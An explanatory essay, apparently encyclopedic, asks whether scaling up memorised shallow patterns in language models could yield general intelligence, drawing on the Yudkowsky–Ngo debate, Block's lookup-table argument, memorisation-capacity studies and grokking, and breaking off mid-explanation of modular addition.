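# Would scaling up the memorisation of shallow patterns produce artificial general intelligence?

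## What the question means and where it came from

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many researchers think they are the most likely route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Others doubt this because they think the models work mainly by storing a vast number of surface regularities from human writing, and that storing more of them would not produce AGI. Some people agree that the models work this way but think that enough stored regularities gradually become understanding. The current wording of the dispute comes from a long written conversation in the autumn of 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and Richard Ngo, an AI safety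 researcher.

### Training, memorisation and generalisation

A model reads and writes text as tokens, each about a word or part of a word. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that start out random. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about, has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes hundreds of billions of tokens and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards zero. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

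This procedure does not determine how the network arrives at a good prediction. After "27 × 18 =" it can lower its error by recalling "486" from a web page, applying a rough rule about last digits, or multiplying. All three count as success in training, and their results differ only on problems that the training text did not contain.

Memorisation means storing information about particular training examples beyond what the general regularities in the data supply. Researchers make that exact in more than one way. The simplest definition is verbatim recall: a model has memorised a passage if, given the tokens that came just before it in the training data, it reproduces the passage word for word. Anyone with access to the model and the data can check this. A stricter definition measures how far a prediction depends on one example having been in training. Researchers train many copies of a model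 on data that include example i and many on data that leave it out, and compare:

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

An obscure person's birthday scores near 1 if it appears on only one page and can't be inferred from anything else. A sum scores near 0 if the model gets it right with or without that example in its training data. The two definitions can disagree about the same text. If a model recites a famous speech perfectly, that is verbatim recall, but when the training data contains a thousand copies of the speech, removing one would change nothing, so that copy scores near 0.

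A shallow pattern is a surface regularity that a system can apply in a few steps without a model of what produces it. For example, knowing that the product of two even numbers ends in an even digit helps in guessing the answers to multiplication problems. This rule doesn't reproduce a passage or depend on any single example, so neither definition of memorisation covers it. A network could contain many such patterns and still score low on both kinds of memorisation. How much text a model can recite is therefore only indirect evidence of whether it works by shallow patterns.

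Generalisation is good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Most of it happens within the training distribution, the range of inputs that the data represent. Out-of-distribution generalisation, to inputs unlike anything in the data, is harder, and the debate about shallow patterns mostly concerns this kind.

"AGI" also has rival definitions. One is based on performance. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Another definition is based on learning, and counts a system as general if it can master a domain that neither its training nor its builders prepared it for. Yudkowsky used this second sense in his conversations with Ngo, where he tied generality to "novel domain learning". The choice matters here because, if most paid work resembles work that people have already written down,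 a system that had memorised enough patterns could meet the first definition without meeting the second.

### The exchange of 2021

The conversations took place on the chat service Discord, moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI, and were about how hard it would be to align a powerful AI, meaning to make it do what its builders intend. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's first session, on 5 September 2021, Ngo suggested that an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals in the real world. He offered GPT-3 as some evidence, since it could do a number of reasoning tasks but was hardly an agent. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was a complicated story, an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", and very unlike the way natural selection built humans. Minutes later he said he suspected that "Stack More Layers" alone, a joking name for making the same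 kind of network bigger, would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. His reason was that gradient descent on GPT-3 had not found sufficiently deep problem-solving patterns.

In this usage, a deep pattern is one that applies to many problems. Yudkowsky's example was a system that learns to drive red cars and can therefore drive blue cars too, whether or not anyone wanted that. On 8 September he added that hard problems break into many subproblems, and that it is easier to solve them all with patterns that overlap and cohere than with a separate trick for each. He suspected that even large amounts of gradient descent on large transformers, the network design behind GPT-3, would not produce this, "but I could be wrong about that".

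Another reason for his doubt was that DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero plays better when it searches further ahead, while GPT-3 had no comparable setting to increase. That reason is much weaker now, because current models do better on hard problems when they write a longer chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model produces for itself before it answers. But developers achieved this by adding further kinds of training, so it hardly counts as a success for layers alone.

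The two also worked out what "shallow" would mean in practice. Yudkowsky proposed that a shallow system would fail on an example mildly outside its data set. He wanted to say that a successor to GPT-3 might predict "27 * 18" and still get the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 wrong. But he conceded that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had already shown that these tasks were close together. The check is reasonable, but nobody specified how far outside the data set counts as "mildly". A model that passes may have learned something deep, or its data may have been broader than the tester thought.

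In a note of 6 November, Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarise the dialogue as his "main idea". His replies answered Ngo's particular questions, and someone with other sticking points would have received different replies. His doubt about layers is therefore best read as a suspicion he stated in September 2021, not as his main idea.

Ngo's considered answer, in a write-up of 25 September, was that a continuous spectrum runs from memorising patterns to general intelligence. To store more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them more abstractly and inferring some parts from others. When the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a world model, an internal representation of how part of the world works. Multiplication is a small-scale example of abstraction replacing memorisation, since one short procedure replaces a list of the products of all 810,000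 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers.

Yudkowsky called this passage correct, but said one could believe all of it and still doubt that GPT-like networks would keep going deeper until they matched the depth humans reach from fewer patterns. Designs before the transformer had also learned shallow patterns and then struggled with deeper ones. The two men therefore agreed that storage under pressure produces abstraction, but disagreed about how far one design could take this. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so his own account is partly hindsight. When they discussed the matter again, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had made something like an advance prediction of it, but it did not convince him that the same architecture with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would perform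 like a human.

Storing more patterns forces abstraction only when storage is limited, a condition of Ngo's argument that neither he nor Yudkowsky pursued. Ngo had described a case of very limited storage on 5 September. The human genome is too small to pass on what parents know, so every child must work the world out afresh, and people are better at novel tasks as a result. Yudkowsky agreed, and later that day named this bottleneck as a reason why humans generalise. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters has no such constraint, at least until its data outgrow it. The spectrum picture alone therefore doesn't show how strong the pressure to abstract is in a given model, which has to be measured.

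### Chimpanzees, culture and thresholds

Both men supported their positions by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species share an ancestor from some millions of years ago and have similar brains, but only humans do science. On 8 September Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection had not trained human ancestors on a much wider range of environments than it had chimpanzees. Human ancestors gained fitness from chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, not from building nuclear power plants. Outwitting others required modelling their minds, a skill human ancestors could then apply to their own. On this account, general ability arose rather suddenly as a by-product of getting better at the same tasks on the same savannah.

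Ngo thought the similarity between human and chimpanzee brains was evidence against a large change in the underlying algorithm, as was the short time evolution had to make one. He listed three other differences that might explain the gap in ability. Human brains are three or four times as big, as he recalled. Humans have small adaptations of motivation and attention, such as infants' focus on language and mimicry, that make them much better at learning from others. They also grow up surrounded by culture. Cultural knowledge accumulates only if each generation copies the last faithfully enough, so a modest improvement in copying can lead to an enormous difference in results. On this view, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but it was never directed towards science. AI systems learn from human culture from the start of training, so Ngo did not expect them to make a sudden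 gain from it later.

The timing of the human leap gives some support to Ngo's account. Vinding (2020) notes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the leap did not come shortly after the human and chimpanzee lines diverged. A long delay would be expected if knowledge had to accumulate first, but it would also fit a late change in the brain, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made the point about aim more bluntly that autumn, when he and Yudkowsky debated the same history. He argued that chimpanzees are poor at science because evolution was not selecting for it. AI developers can select for it directly, and should therefore get it with far fewer resources. Yudkowsky described a quantity he called G, which brains produce and which is useful only in large amounts. As late as a thousand years ago, a cheetah could outrun anything that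 human intelligence had built, and an investor interested in speed would have put money into muscles and tendons. Then the amount of G grew large enough for people to build engines. Both accounts fit what happened. They differ on whether a smaller amount of G would have been useful to somebody deliberately looking for uses, which nobody was doing in the history of life.

In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman cited claims that the correlation between IQ and job success is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but nearer 0.2 for simple manual labour. He presumed it would be lower still for animals that graze or have no hands. If intelligence helps an animal such as a whale so little, there was little selection pressure for better reasoning, and the rarity of very intelligent species is weak evidence, in either direction, about what would happen to a network that engineers enlarge on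 purpose.

Ngo tried to make his view testable. He predicted that chimpanzees with human motivations and a human upbringing could do a range of jobs, mainly manual ones. The closest real evidence comes from animals like Washoe, a chimpanzee raised in a human family. Ngo called those results moderately impressive but very uncertain, with a probable bias towards positive findings. He also predicted that an AI trained only to answer questions would find real-world tasks hard for the same reason that chimpanzees find science hard. Beth Barnes, commenting on a draft, doubted the parallel because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than chimpanzee society and science. Developers have since turned text predictors into agents that carry out long software tasks, which supports Barnes's view. This is only a partial test, because Ngo was describing systems without specific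 training for such work.

The dispute about biology is part of a more general disagreement about whether progress is smooth or abrupt. In the later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth functions. He said culture was a threshold for humanity and concluded that AI would have some odd thresholds of its own. Ngo replied that people will fill in whatever AI cannot yet do, which smooths the effects. He argued that humanity acquired culture so abruptly because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from. Yudkowsky accepted something like this about the economy but did not think it removed the jump in ability.

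Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for a newsletter in November 2021, thought the disagreement was about how heuristics develop. A heuristic is a simple rule that works for some range of inputs and fails outside it. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Shah expected heuristics to get "less and less shallow" gradually until they amounted to real planning, and understood Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change of kind. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", a threshold at which systems start to work really well far beyond their training environments, as humans do and chimpanzees don't.

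All of this is weak evidence about language models. The transition happened once, and brain size, attention, language and culture all changed during it, so no one can isolate the effect of each. Two possibilities remain, and studies of actual networks are a far better way to distinguish between them.

### A shallow mind that proves theorems

Yudkowsky did not hold that shallow patterns are weak. On 5 September he sketched a hypothetical about the abc conjecture, a famous statement in number theory. Take positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, let c = a + b, and multiply together the distinct primes that divide any of the three. The product is usually larger than c, but there are rare exceptions such as 5 + 27 = 32, where it is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture is that, for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples (a, b, c) have c greater than the product raised to the power 1 +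 ε. In 2021 most specialists did not accept the only proposed proof, by Shinichi Mochizuki.

Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof. He said a plausible, though not certain, plan for producing the proof would be to build a shallow mind that had memorised a great many relatively shallow patterns of proof through self-play. It would never abstract mathematics as deeply as people do, but "the sheer width of memory and sheer depth of search" would make up for that. He added, "I am not sure, to be clear, that this would work," and claimed only that his model of intelligence did not rule it out.

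A network uses its stored patterns to generate promising next steps in a proof. An outer search program, like the one DeepMind's AlphaZero used for chess and Go, follows these steps down many branches, and a proof checker rejects every branch that contains an error. Yudkowsky thought a GPT-like mathematician would need an outer framework like this to direct the search. The checker allows the system to be wrong almost all the time while wasting only computation, but few activities outside mathematics and programming have such a reliable check.

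The hypothetical therefore allows only that storage and search together might surpass the best humans in one domain, and leaves open whether anything would carry over to the next. In the later conversation Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", and Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science. His usual example of a deep problem was inventing nanotechnology. He thought it would require discarding the generalisations that had produced earlier answers and finding new ways to represent the questions, in domains that take too much computation to simulate a billion times. Even there he could not absolutely rule out a skilled scientist that thinks "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour", though he said it would surprise him. Commenting on Ngo's write-up, he was willing to suppose that something might prove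 the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ends, but he called designing nanomachinery a different order of problem. A finished proof would not show how deep the thinking behind it was.

### What "just pattern matching" leaves open

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* cites them for the view that a model's output means nothing until a reader projects meaning onto it. People have since used the phrase, along with "pattern matcher", "look-up table" and "autocomplete", to make a different claim, that there are things the models will never be able to do.

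Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, objected to the word "just" in such descriptions. He accepted that models detect patterns and that their training on human text shapes what they write. But he argued that the descriptions also imply claims that are false or not obviously true, above all that models only memorise by rote and cannot generalise to data unlike their training data. Those claims are empirical and need evidence beyond the label itself. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, makes a related complaint that the phrase describes the pressure applied in training rather than the system it produces. The objection seems right, but rejecting a bad argument for pessimism does not justify optimism, since a model that sometimes generalises might still do so too seldom or need too many resources to do it.

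That leaves two claims that critics of language models often conflate. The strong claim is that the models only memorise. One clear case of a network using a rule to compute correct answers, on inputs that were not in its training data, is enough to refute it. The weak claim is that the models memorise too much, storing answers that a better learner would infer, so that they need ever more parameters, data and computing as the variety of tasks grows. A single success or mistake cannot settle this claim, because it is about efficiency. It is also the more serious worry about AGI, because a method that could do anything in principle may still be impractical. A complete table of answers, for example, would be too large to build.

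Whether more memorisation of shallow patterns could amount to general intelligence thus depends on four questions:

1. Could storage be general in principle, if size were no object?
2. Is storage what present systems do, or do they also learn rules and build world models?
3. Does scale deepen what a network learns, as Ngo expected, or does it mostly add more of the same?
4. Does generality need depth at all, or could enough shallow steps, chained together and checked, do the work of deep ones?

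## What a pure lookup table could and could not do

A lookup table is the simplest system that only stores. It pairs every input with a stored answer and does no computation beyond finding the entry. The best-known thought experiment about one comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can pass the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

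### Block's machine

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a large team of programmers who list every conversation in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine then finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and continues this way until the hour ends. A smaller version is a tree that holds one reply for each thing the judge might say at each point. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would have said.

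Each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so the machine would seem to learn. A judge could invent a card game, explain the rules and play a few hands, and the list would contain a sensible way to continue. Block argued that a big enough table could also run a robot that acts as intelligently as a person in every situation, because senses with finite resolution can deliver only finitely many different inputs in a given time. Such a robot would meet the definition of AGI based on performance but not the one based on learning, because its programmers would have prepared all its responses in advance.

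Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compared the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. He therefore held that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. He admitted that he could say little about what kind of processing intelligence needs, except that the table's is too simple.

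McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argued that the table cannot be dismissed so quickly. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. Automatic rules for rewriting programs could in principle turn it into a table that gives the same replies, without anyone having to think of those replies. McDermott argued that if the original program has mental states, the table should be credited with them too, because it is just an optimised version of that program. This answers Block's remark about the programmers, though Block had already said that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be equally unintelligent. On both accounts, something else has to work out the answers first unless the table arises by accident, so a table could otherwise contain the proof of an open conjecture only if its makers, or the program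 they converted, had found one.

### How large the table would have to be

Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A prompt of 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, can then be any of 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ sequences. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom would cover one in 10²⁰ of these prompts.

Most of those prompts are gibberish, but a table that left them out would still be too large to build. Block started from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and assumed, arbitrarily as he said, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A large data centre could store a reply to each of those. But each further sentence from the judge multiplies the number of histories by 10¹⁵, so after six sentences there are 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a full hour, with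 100 sentences in all, Block's figure was 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

Block replied that his machine need only be logically possible, because he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is enough for his purpose, but an engineer can ignore a machine that nobody could build. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had described the task of intelligence as averting an exponential explosion of search. A defender of the Turing test could therefore add the condition that sensible replies count as intelligence only if the resources needed to produce them don't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block thought this conceded his point, since the new condition concerns the inside of the machine. He added that human brains might only postpone the explosion long enough to get by, in which case a strict version of the condition would exclude people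 too.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepted Block's logic but argued that a judge can check the extra condition from outside. Suppose a judge picks k sequences of remarks at random from all the possible ones, and the system replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. If the system could handle fewer than half of all possible sequences, the probability of this result would be below exp(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 samples and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A modest test therefore supports a conclusion about a vast number of untested conversations.

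English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2ⁿ likely conversations of n characters. A lookup table needs entries for a fixed share of them, so each extra character doubles its size. Shieber generously estimated that the universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, enough for a table covering conversations of about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. Block had speculated that if matter were infinitely divisible, the whole table might fit inside a head. Shieber replied that, according to work in quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides.

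*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) further lowers the limit on how long a table could sustain a conversation, to about 27 seconds, because signals from the far side of a huge table take time to arrive. This limit does not depend on any assumption about the size of the universe. A table with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words. By the same measure, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, could hold a complete table for conversations of about 41 characters.

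A small system that replies well across so many inputs therefore cannot be a table. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes how some critics of the philosopher John Searle built on this point. They argued that we can explain how a compact program could pass the test only by supposing that it contains representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson found this reply extremely interesting but was reluctant to take a position on whether size could decide if a program is sentient. He concluded more narrowly that, since a finite table would pass, anyone who thinks computers can never pass has to argue about how many resources a program would need. He saw no compelling evidence that it would need as many as the astronomically large table.

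Compactness is also weaker evidence of depth than Searle's critics suggested, because rough rules that combine freely can cover an enormous number of inputs in little space. Block considered a hybrid that added a "bag of tricks" to a fairly small set of stored conversations. The tricks would be like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. Block expected them only to postpone the explosion, but perhaps for long enough to match ordinary human conversation. This hybrid is much closer than the pure table to what critics believe language models are, and Shieber's arithmetic does not rule it out.

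The sampling step requires questions drawn at random from everything a judge could ask. People mostly ask about familiar subjects, so a machine with stored replies to common questions could do well for a long time. Shieber pointed out that a judge who keeps to topics the programmers prepared learns nothing about the machine's general capacity, even if its answers are good.

### Answering from the nearest example

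When an input is not in the table, a program can return the answer stored for the most similar example, a method called nearest-neighbour prediction. If similar inputs have similar answers, this method generalises to inputs outside the table, so a much smaller table might be enough. The size needed depends on the number of dimensions, which are the independent quantities needed to describe an input.

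If each quantity runs from 0 to 1 and reliable answers require stored examples spaced e apart, one quantity needs about 1/e examples and d quantities, or dimensions, need about (1/e)^d. At a spacing of 0.1, that is 10 examples for one dimension, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. For 100 dimensions it is 10¹⁰⁰, the same as the number of 20-token prompts, and even a small grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions. Halving the spacing to gain precision multiplies the number of examples by 2^d.

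If inputs really vary in all these ways, almost every new one is far from everything in any table that people could build. The nearest entry is also not much closer than the average one. For example, among a million random points in a cube with 1,000 dimensions, the one nearest to a new random point will be only about 8 per cent closer than the average one.

Real inputs don't fill the cube. Photographs of faces, for instance, differ in far fewer ways than their pixels could, and if only five quantities matter, 100,000 examples are enough at a spacing of 0.1. But someone or something has to find those five quantities, and adding examples to a table with a fixed measure of similarity doesn't find them. In multiplication, "27 × 18" and "27 × 19" differ by one character, but their answers are 486 and 513. "54 × 9" looks quite different from "27 × 18" and also equals 486. A measure of similarity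 that put those two next to each other would already contain a good deal of multiplication. When a nearest-example system keeps succeeding on inputs unlike the ones it has stored, this is mostly because of its measure of similarity, and a network that learned such a measure would be doing more than storing examples.

### Counts of word sequences

A crude way to measure the similarity of two passages of text is to check whether their last few words match. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how well this approach reproduces a transformer's predictions. An N-gram rule finds every place in the training data where a short sequence of tokens occurs and counts which token came next. Nguyen's rules used up to seven tokens of context and could keep each token, ignore it or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", one rule would count what followed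 that exact phrase, and another would count what followed "the", any word and then "dog". The largest set had 378 rules.

Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter network on short children's stories that GPT-4 had written in simple language. On stories outside the training data, the best rule and the network agreed on the most likely next token 79% of the time. For a 1.4-billion-parameter network and text from Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

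Nguyen chose the "best" rule for each prediction in hindsight, by looking at the network's output and picking the rule that came closest to it. A fixed rule, which always used the longest run of recent tokens (up to seven) that also occurred in the training data, agreed with the network only 57% of the time on the stories and 44% on Wikipedia. Replacing the network with a table of counts would require a way to choose the right rule in advance, which Nguyen did not have. He therefore called his results descriptions of the predictions, not explanations.

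There are good reasons to doubt that the 79% would hold for harder text. Simple stories reuse a small stock of phrases, so a sequence from a new story often has a match in the training data. Longer sequences from an encyclopedia seldom do, and on Wikipedia the fixed rule did no better when its context grew from four tokens to seven. A step in a proof or a line of a program may also depend on something hundreds of tokens back, which a seven-token rule cannot use. Nguyen gave the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, and he thought it clear that leading models go well beyond rules like his.

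The share of tokens on which the rules and the network agree also doesn't measure how much of the content the rules capture, because much of any text is easy to predict and the disagreements may fall on the words that matter most to the meaning. Even for the children's stories, if agreement at each token were independent of the others, the rules would match the network through a whole 20-token sentence less than 1% of the time.

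Nguyen also found that, during training, the network's predictions first moved towards the rules with short contexts and then away from them, while continuing to approach the rules that use six or seven tokens. This looks like the gradual progress from shallower to deeper patterns that Ngo expected, but the rules use at most seven tokens, so they can show only the beginning of it.

### Cunningham's theory

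Tom Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (April 2026), an unfinished draft, applies the idea of a table to whole tasks instead of single tokens. Cunningham proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains "sufficiently similar tasks". He reasons that models have more training data than people but generalise less well. He therefore separates how difficult a task is from how rare it is, and predicts that rarity matters relatively more to a model's success than to a person's.

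Cunningham's example is chess and "chmess", a version of chess with slightly altered rules. A typical person might be somewhat better at chess than at chmess, but he expects a typical language model to be far better at chess, because so much of its skill comes from imitation. He gives no measurements for this. He notes that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and suggests that the big laboratories all train on similar material. The same correlation would appear if some models had more general ability than others.

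Under the theory, a model can also do a rare task if the task breaks down into common ones. Few people have asked a computer to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia, but both parts are routine. Cunningham uses the same idea, in a passage he has marked for correction, to explain why models fail more often at software tasks that take people longer. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to include a rare one. If each part had a 5% chance of being rare, independently of the others, a task with 20 parts would have only a 36% chance of containing no rare parts.

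Without some limit, this clause would make the theory untestable. Every computation breaks down into trivial steps, such as copying a symbol or comparing two digits, and the training data is full of those, so the clause would allow a model to succeed at anything a computer can do. Cunningham restricts it to tasks that break down easily, but he gives no way to tell in advance which tasks those are, just as he gives no measure of similarity. Any success or failure can then be explained afterwards by saying that the task did or did not break down easily. For example, Cunningham chose chmess to illustrate weakness, but to play it a model has to read the new rules, list the legal moves and compare the positions they lead to, which are all familiar kinds of task. The clause could therefore predict that a model would succeed at chmess.

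Finding a good way to break up an unfamiliar problem is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence, and a lookup table cannot do it unless someone has stored the breakdown. How well models break up such problems, and how reliably they carry out the resulting steps, are separate empirical questions.

Cunningham's comparison between models and people is easier to test. Researchers could choose a measure of similarity before the experiment, count the similar tasks in the training data, and rate each task's difficulty by how well people do it without practice. For chmess, they could write several sets of altered rules, give every player the full rules, and compare how much worse models and experienced human players become. If the models' play worsened no more than the people's, that would count against the theory, however its defenders divided the game into parts. The main practical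 obstacle is that the leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can only estimate how rare a task is.

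## When a network stores examples and when it learns a rule

Gradient descent can turn the same network into something close to a lookup table or into a program that computes its answers. The outcome depends on the data, the size of the network and the length of training. Researchers have studied this mostly in small networks with artificial tasks, where they know exactly how much there is to store.

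### Networks that fit random labels

An older explanation of generalisation was that a model that can represent only simple relationships cannot fit noise, so if it fits its training data, it has probably found a real pattern. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that this does not explain why image networks generalise. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. Standard networks still learned all the training labels, with no change to the training settings. On new pictures their error was about 90%, the same as for random guessing.

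When trained on the true labels, the same kinds of network do well on new pictures, so a network can have enough room to memorise its whole training set and still generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts Zhang and colleagues' finding that regularisation, which is any technique that discourages complicated solutions during training, can help networks generalise but is neither necessary nor sufficient. Something else about the data, the network design or gradient descent must favour rules when there are rules to find.

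### How much a network can store

To find the limit of storage, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on sequences that contain nothing to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was a random choice from 2,048. One token then carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information and a sequence carries 704, none of which a rule can predict. A trained network that gives the correct next token probability p reduces the cost of writing that token down to −log₂ p bits. For N sequences, the amount stored is the total saving:

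stored bits = 704 × N − (sum of −log₂ p over all tokens)

As N grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, and the paper's headline figure is 3.6. These are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss denser ways of packing the data. The networks had at most about 20 million parameters. Other set-ups give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a measurement of 0.785 in tiny networks that stored random answers to arithmetic questions.

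At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters would hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 0.45 terabytes. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes per token, is 60 terabytes of raw text, about 133 times as much.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because text is compressible. The 7-billion-parameter model that Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* needs about 4.25 bits per token to encode text outside its training data. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens shrink to about 8 terabytes, only 18 times the capacity. A better predictor that needed 2 bits per token would reduce the ratio to about 8, so the whole training set still wouldn't fit. A compressor can compress text this much only because it already contains the regularities of the language.

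A great deal of the training data could still fit. At 4.25 bits per token, 0.45 terabytes can hold about 850 billion tokens, or more than eight million books of 100,000 tokens each. A model could therefore rely heavily on a huge store of memorised text, even though the limit prevents it from storing everything it was trained on.

### What happens when the data outgrow the network

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment using web text with duplicates removed. They compared each network with a reference model, usually one trained on much more text. To avoid counting general knowledge as storage, they counted only the information about a passage that the network had and the reference model lacked.

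With little data, the networks stored individual passages. Once the data exceeded their capacity, they stored less about each passage and began to predict new text better. Networks trained on very small sets could always reproduce the rest of a training passage from its first 32 tokens. Networks trained on the largest sets completed training passages no more often than new ones, so their remaining successes came from good prediction.

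Morris and colleagues suggest that a network which can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them. Ngo proposed the same mechanism in 2021. His argument requires more training text than a model's parameters can hold, and the figures show that current models are trained on far more than that. The argument applies less well to text that occurs many times. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that repetition is a main cause of verbatim recall, and that models can also piece a passage together from near-copies.

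Image generators go through a similar change. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained them on increasingly large sets of pictures. The generators reproduced their training pictures when the set was small and produced new ones when it was large. At intermediate sizes, some outputs were stable patterns that matched no training picture, a sign that the stored examples had begun to merge. Larger generators needed more pictures to make this change. A bigger network can therefore still memorise a dataset that is large enough for a smaller one to generalise from, which is a reason not to assume that size alone leads to deeper learning.

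### Why some memorising is unavoidable

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a learner may have to memorise to reach the lowest possible error on data with a long tail, where a large share of inputs belong to kinds that are individually rare. The learner often has only one example of such a kind and can't tell whether it is a fluke or the first of many.

Suppose there are 100,000 training examples, and a fifth of all inputs come from 20,000 rare kinds, each making up one input in 100,000. About 37% of these kinds will appear exactly once in training, and together they make up 7.4% of future inputs. A learner can get those inputs right if it stores the label of each lone example, but if it dismisses lone examples as noise, it will get them wrong or have to guess. Some of the stored examples will be mislabelled, and *SoK* (2023), a review of research on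 memorisation, notes that a learner cannot distinguish these from useful rare examples during training. But storing a mislabelled example does little harm if nothing like it appears again.

Feldman's argument needs three assumptions. Many kinds of example must be so rare that each appears about once in the training set, a new member of a kind must resemble the stored one, and the labels of other kinds must not reveal its label. The last assumption matters most here, and it holds for birthdays but fails for multiplication. The theory is also about assigning labels, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, calls it unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

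Even a better learner would have to store arbitrary facts, so the complaint that language models memorise too much applies to only some of what they store. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can even help a network with new problems, because it can combine them in ways that the training data did not contain.

### Grokking

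The clearest case of a network switching from storing examples to learning a rule comes from arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of a table of answers and tested them on the rest. Some networks learned every training answer while doing no better than chance on the test. With much more training, they reached perfect test scores. The researchers called this delayed change grokking, and it took longer with smaller training sets.

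Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 90 + 50 gives 27, because 140 − 113 = 27. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. The network's accuracy on these sums soon reached 100%, while its accuracy on the others stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100% too.

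The trained network adds by rotation:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine.
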